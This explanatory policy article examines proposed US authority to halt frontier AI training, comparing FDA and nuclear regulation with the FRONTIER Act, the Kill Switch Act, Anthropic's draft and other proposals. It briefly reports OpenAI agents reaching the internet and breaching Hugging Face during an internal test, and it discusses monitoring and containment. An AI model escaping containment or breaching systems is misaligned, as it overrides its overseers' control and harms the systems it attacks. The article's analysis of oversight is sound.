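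The order of events suggests that staff pressure did not lead OpenAI to stop training its most capable models. In the second week of September, Altman told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. It stopped the training without waiting for those rivals, after one of the models reached the internet on 20 September.

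## What would a working authority to halt look like?

US regulators can stop a drug trial by phone and order a nuclear plant to shut down immediately. Congress could give an official similar power over AI, but it would have to decide who must prove what, and how soon a court could reverse a mistake. Of the six main proposals in late 2026, the FRONTIER Act has the most complete procedure. The bipartisan bill would let the commerce secretary halt a training run immediately. The secretary would have to show that the model posed a catastrophic risk, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that risk.

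### Drug trials and nuclear plants

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send its plan and safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. An official can impose a hold by telephone. The company must also report, within seven days, any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, so the FDA can learn of a danger while the trial is still running.

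The FDA can impose a hold if a trial poses an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. The second ground puts the burden on the company, because the trial can't proceed while the drug's risks are unknown. The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days, and reply within 30 days after the company fully answers its concerns. A company that disagrees can appeal to more senior officials and eventually sue, but judges rarely overrule the agency on scientific questions.

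The rule is stricter for nuclear power, where nobody can build or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the applicant must prove that the reactor will be safe. Approval can take years. In March 2008 the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors, and they received their licences in February 2012. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide such applications within 18 months.

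Once a plant has its licence, the NRC's staff must justify any order to shut it down, although the order can take effect at once if safety requires it. The owner can ask a hearing board to lift an immediate order that lacks "adequate evidence", a fairly low standard, and can later go to a federal appeals court. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had happened. The plant stayed closed for two years.

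Neither regime fits AI very well. A clinical hold protects the people in a trial, but the company can keep making the drug and testing it on animals. Training a model is closer to that laboratory work, so halting a run would go further than the FDA does. The government has stopped laboratory research before, but mostly by withholding money. From October 2014 to December 2017, it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Withholding money wouldn't stop frontier developers, because they don't depend on federal grants.

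Nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a reactor core is to melt, and they have decades of records from similar reactors. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for a model. When the evidence is this poor, the outcome usually depends on who has the burden of proof. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe would stop most frontier runs, while requiring the government to prove that it is dangerous would stop few.

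Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation will fail for this reason, Common Dreams reported. They fear that a dangerous model would receive official approval. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by making developers prove narrower, testable claims, for instance that agents in training cannot reach the internet and that monitors would notice if they tried.

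### The live proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

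Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban the most capable systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has set rules. The other three proposals come from the industry: Anthropic's leaked draft bill, Dario Amodei's five principles of 30 November, and a standards body suggested by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

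| Proposal | Stage it reaches | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Appeal | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training, internal use and release | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | Commerce | Hearing, then federal court in Washington | Overrides rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced; in House committees |
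| Anthropic's leaked draft | Release and use; apparently also development | Imminent risk on the same scale, from three listed causes | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce | Presumably an ordinary federal appeal | Similar, and also bars states from suspending models | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |
| Amodei's principles | Training, internal use and release | Failure to meet safety requirements | Government | Mostly the developer | Left for legislation | States could go further in most areas | Outline in an essay |
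| Sanders–Casar bill | All advanced development | None for the pause; human-level ability for the ban | Congress, then a new agency | No case needed for the pause | Not in the official summary | Not in the official summary | Announced 3 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Deployed systems | Catastrophic harm, or the ability to cause it | Homeland security secretary | Not in the sponsors' summary | Not in the sponsors' summary | Not in the sponsors' summary | Introduced 23 July |
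| Hassabis's standards body | Release; perhaps a coordinated slowdown | Model reaches set scores on benchmarks | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Developer, once review is compulsory | Left open | Left open | Published 14 July |

The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow or stop their systems, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. Its sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill, but the OpenAI agents involved were in an internal test, and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes a power over deployed models. Whether the bill would have covered those agents depends on its definition of "covered technology", which the homeland security secretary would update every year under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

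### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, which includes training. The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. It would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to respond or fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent to wait.

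The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, Commerce would need to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, the same phrase the NRC uses for immediate shutdowns. To continue the halt, the secretary would have to make written findings and issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh findings.

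A developer could not go to court until it received a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The developer would have a long wait if the secretary had made a mistake. At Anthropic's rate of spending, roughly $33 million a day, a 45-day halt to all training, research and internal use would idle about $1.5 billion worth of computing. An order against a single run would cost much less.

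The maximum civil penalty for disobeying an order is $10 million a day, less than a third of that spending. Executives would probably worry more about the prison sentence of up to 10 years for anyone who wilfully broke one.

The bill loosely defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe is not close. A court might read it more narrowly, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add very little. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the bill sets no probability threshold. Two experts could agree that a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage and still disagree about whether that risk was material.

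The power covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the state laws. Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it to account for better training methods.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to check their safety practices. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises this arrangement because verifiers could change their methods as models change, without a new law. A smaller frontier developer could still receive an emergency order but would have no verifier to warn the secretary.

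### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. The bill would allow a model to be blocked if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, a test close to the one in the FRONTIER Act. But the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

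The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, Hashim reported. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model alone.

Critics also disliked the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim credited Anthropic for the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research, which he considered better than those in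 the FRONTIER Act.

There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the export-control order in June and saw no published evidence for it, and a president can influence a cabinet secretary more easily than a court. Judges can also act quickly, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. The draft's bigger problem is that Commerce would have to prove a hard-to-measure danger to a judge who is instructed to weigh the downsides of acting but not those of waiting.

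Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments before training or internal deployment, safety tests backed by a government power to block models, and thresholds that a developer must meet before going further. Bullock liked many of these ideas but pointed out that the company's draft contained none of them. He wants someone to write the bill Amodei described so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

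### Should federal law replace state law?

President Trump has called since November 2025 for a single federal AI standard instead of 50 state ones, according to WLF (2026). Almost every negotiation over AI in Congress therefore involves preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026).

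The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. A supporter of halts might accept this exchange, because none of those laws gives an official a clear power to stop a run. But if a commerce secretary refused to act, states would have given up their own rules and gained little. The bill would partly make up for this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue for penalties.

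The FRONTIER Act would leave laws that apply to everyone in force. It would therefore probably not affect most of the nonprofits' lawsuit to freeze AI development, which relies on California's general law of unfair competition and public nuisance. Anthropic's draft could end the case, because it would stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

Congress can divide authority over a technology between the federal government and the states, as it has with nuclear power. The federal government alone regulates the safety of reactors, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. The next year the Court allowed state juries to award damages for radiation injuries. Amodei now wants a similar division for AI. In a passage quoted by TheZvi, he wrote that a federal bill should mostly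 be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave existing liability law intact.

### One model, three procedures

Suppose a developer is training a model it plans to keep for its own research. The full run will take 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Halfway through, engineers test a saved copy and find that it can break into well-defended companies without human help. The developer tightens its network controls and wants to finish the run. An independent evaluator who works there doubts the controls will hold.

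Under the **FRONTIER Act**, if the evaluator is a licensed verifier and decides that the risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the secretary. On day 3, the secretary could halt the run with a provisional order. The developer would have until day 13 to ask for a hearing and might wait until day 43 for the decision. The provisional order would lapse on day 48 unless the secretary had issued a final order, which could extend the halt to about day 138.

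The developer would probably argue that nothing is imminent, because the model has no internet connection. The secretary could answer that the risk is already present, and that a literal reading requires only that. The size of the run also matters. This model has already used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the bill's threshold. If the full run were only 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer could argue that the secretary had no power over the model until the run was two-thirds complete.

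Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would again have 72 hours to report the risk. Commerce would then have to prepare its own case and file it in court, where the developer's experts and the government's experts would disagree about a kind of danger that has never caused harm on the required scale. The run could continue until the judge ruled, and would continue to the end if the judge wasn't convinced.

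The standards body that Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would not stop this run, because it would test models before release and the developer in this example doesn't plan to release anything. Developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Later, the models would have to pass the body's tests before developers could sell them in the United States. Hassabis mentions that the body might try to coordinate a slowdown among all the leading companies, but he gives no procedure for it.

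### Can anyone check that a run has stopped?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets penalties for breaking an order but no procedure for inspecting a data centre. In practice the government would rely on the verifier, who would have access to the developer's records at any time, and on employees, who might face prison for helping to continue a banned run.

A large pretraining run is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that speed a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so 100,000 chips would need 29 days and 10,000 chips would need more than nine months. Newer chips are faster, but the developer would still need a great deal of hardware and electricity.

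Inspectors would find reinforcement learning harder to detect. Much of that work consists of running the model while it attempts tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. One useful difference is that only training changes the model's weights. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they are using. Developers would keep records showing which run had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

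This could work inside one country, where officials can enter a building and seize records, but it would be much harder between rival countries. International nuclear inspectors can use cameras and seals to check that nobody has moved uranium, but someone can copy a model's weights without leaving a physical trace. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Amodei supports, would at least require exported chips to report their location, though not what they are computing.

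The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed protections against the dangers of AI. This would be easier to verify, because inspectors could see a building site from the road or by satellite. But a developer could keep training on the chips it already had.

### Who should hold the power?

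Any official who can halt a dangerous model can also threaten a company for political reasons. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises this concern about the Kill Switch Act, because the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The FRONTIER Act has more protection against abuse than the June export-control order did, because the secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting an order, inform Congress within three days and publish final orders. But one political appointee would still make the decision.

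The bill would also forbid any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June order, which Lutnick justified by citing the danger of foreign military intelligence. A later secretary could give the same reason and avoid the bill's procedure.

Congress could instead give the authority to a commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. This structure makes sudden political decisions harder but not impossible. President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025.

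**Capture.** A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. He would exempt non-frontier models built by startups and universities, which should limit the burden on smaller rivals. But developers would provide most of the money and would help design the first tests. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with Google, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

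Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works only because a government agency and nearly a century of securities law back it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI body would probably also need a public agency to confirm a halt. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA in July.

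The Commerce Department has its own conflict of interest, because it also promotes American business. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up partly because critics thought that promoting the industry had weakened the commission's regulation of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency for AI and other digital technology, which would avoid this conflict but take time to build.

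**Free speech.** Courts are very suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance. In 1979 a federal judge did block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. As in the nonprofits' suit, a halt to training should be easier to defend than a ban on release. The Cato Institute did not think the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan created major new problems for speech, but wanted stronger protections in it. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information the public can already find elsewhere, which partly addresses this concern.

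A better authority could borrow from several of these models. The developer would have to file its testing and containment plans before a large run and submit results at fixed points. Missing or inadequate results would be enough to pause the run, as with a clinical hold. An official could also order an immediate stop on adequate evidence of danger, as the NRC can, and a judge would review the order within days instead of weeks. Companies might still write reports that satisfied the rules without making anyone safer, and TheZvi expects some to try, so evaluators would need the right to check the results themselves.

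### Bans, speed limits and China

Sanders and Casar would ban a whole category of AI systems instead of having officials judge models one at a time, and individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. The ban would cover any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could overthrow the government. Lawyers would immediately argue over the first part of this definition, because some models already on sale match people at a wide range of mental tasks. But if "broad" meant nearly all tasks, the ban might apply too late.

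A ban on recursive self-improvement has the same definition problem. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days partly avoids it, because the wait starts when a developer finishes a model, an observable event. Officials would still have to decide which research the developer must postpone. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that such waits would not stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

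Competition with China is the most common objection to any of these measures. An article in Mint sets out the argument that a pause could not last, because the United States and China are each desperate not to fall behind. But under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order would stop one company's model for up to 135 days, while other American developers continued. Amodei thinks China usually trails by six to 12 months, which is longer than that delay.

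The objection is much stronger against an open-ended pause for the whole American industry. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. But their pause would start before any such agreement existed and last until the new agency was working. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes using trade as leverage for a deal on the pace of development. Such a deal would still need a kind of verification nobody has built yet.

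### The next Congress

Like the federal whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Once Democrats control both chambers, their committee chairs can hold hearings and bring stronger bills to a vote. But most bills need 60 votes to proceed in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He has said he will never "stifle" AI, so he is very unlikely to sign the Sanders–Casar pause.

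A compromise like the FRONTIER Act has a better chance, because Trump wants a national standard and many Democrats want one that officials can enforce. They would still have to agree on how much power the states should give up. Lorica expects many of the proposals to struggle in Congress but thinks some could become tests for candidates in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.
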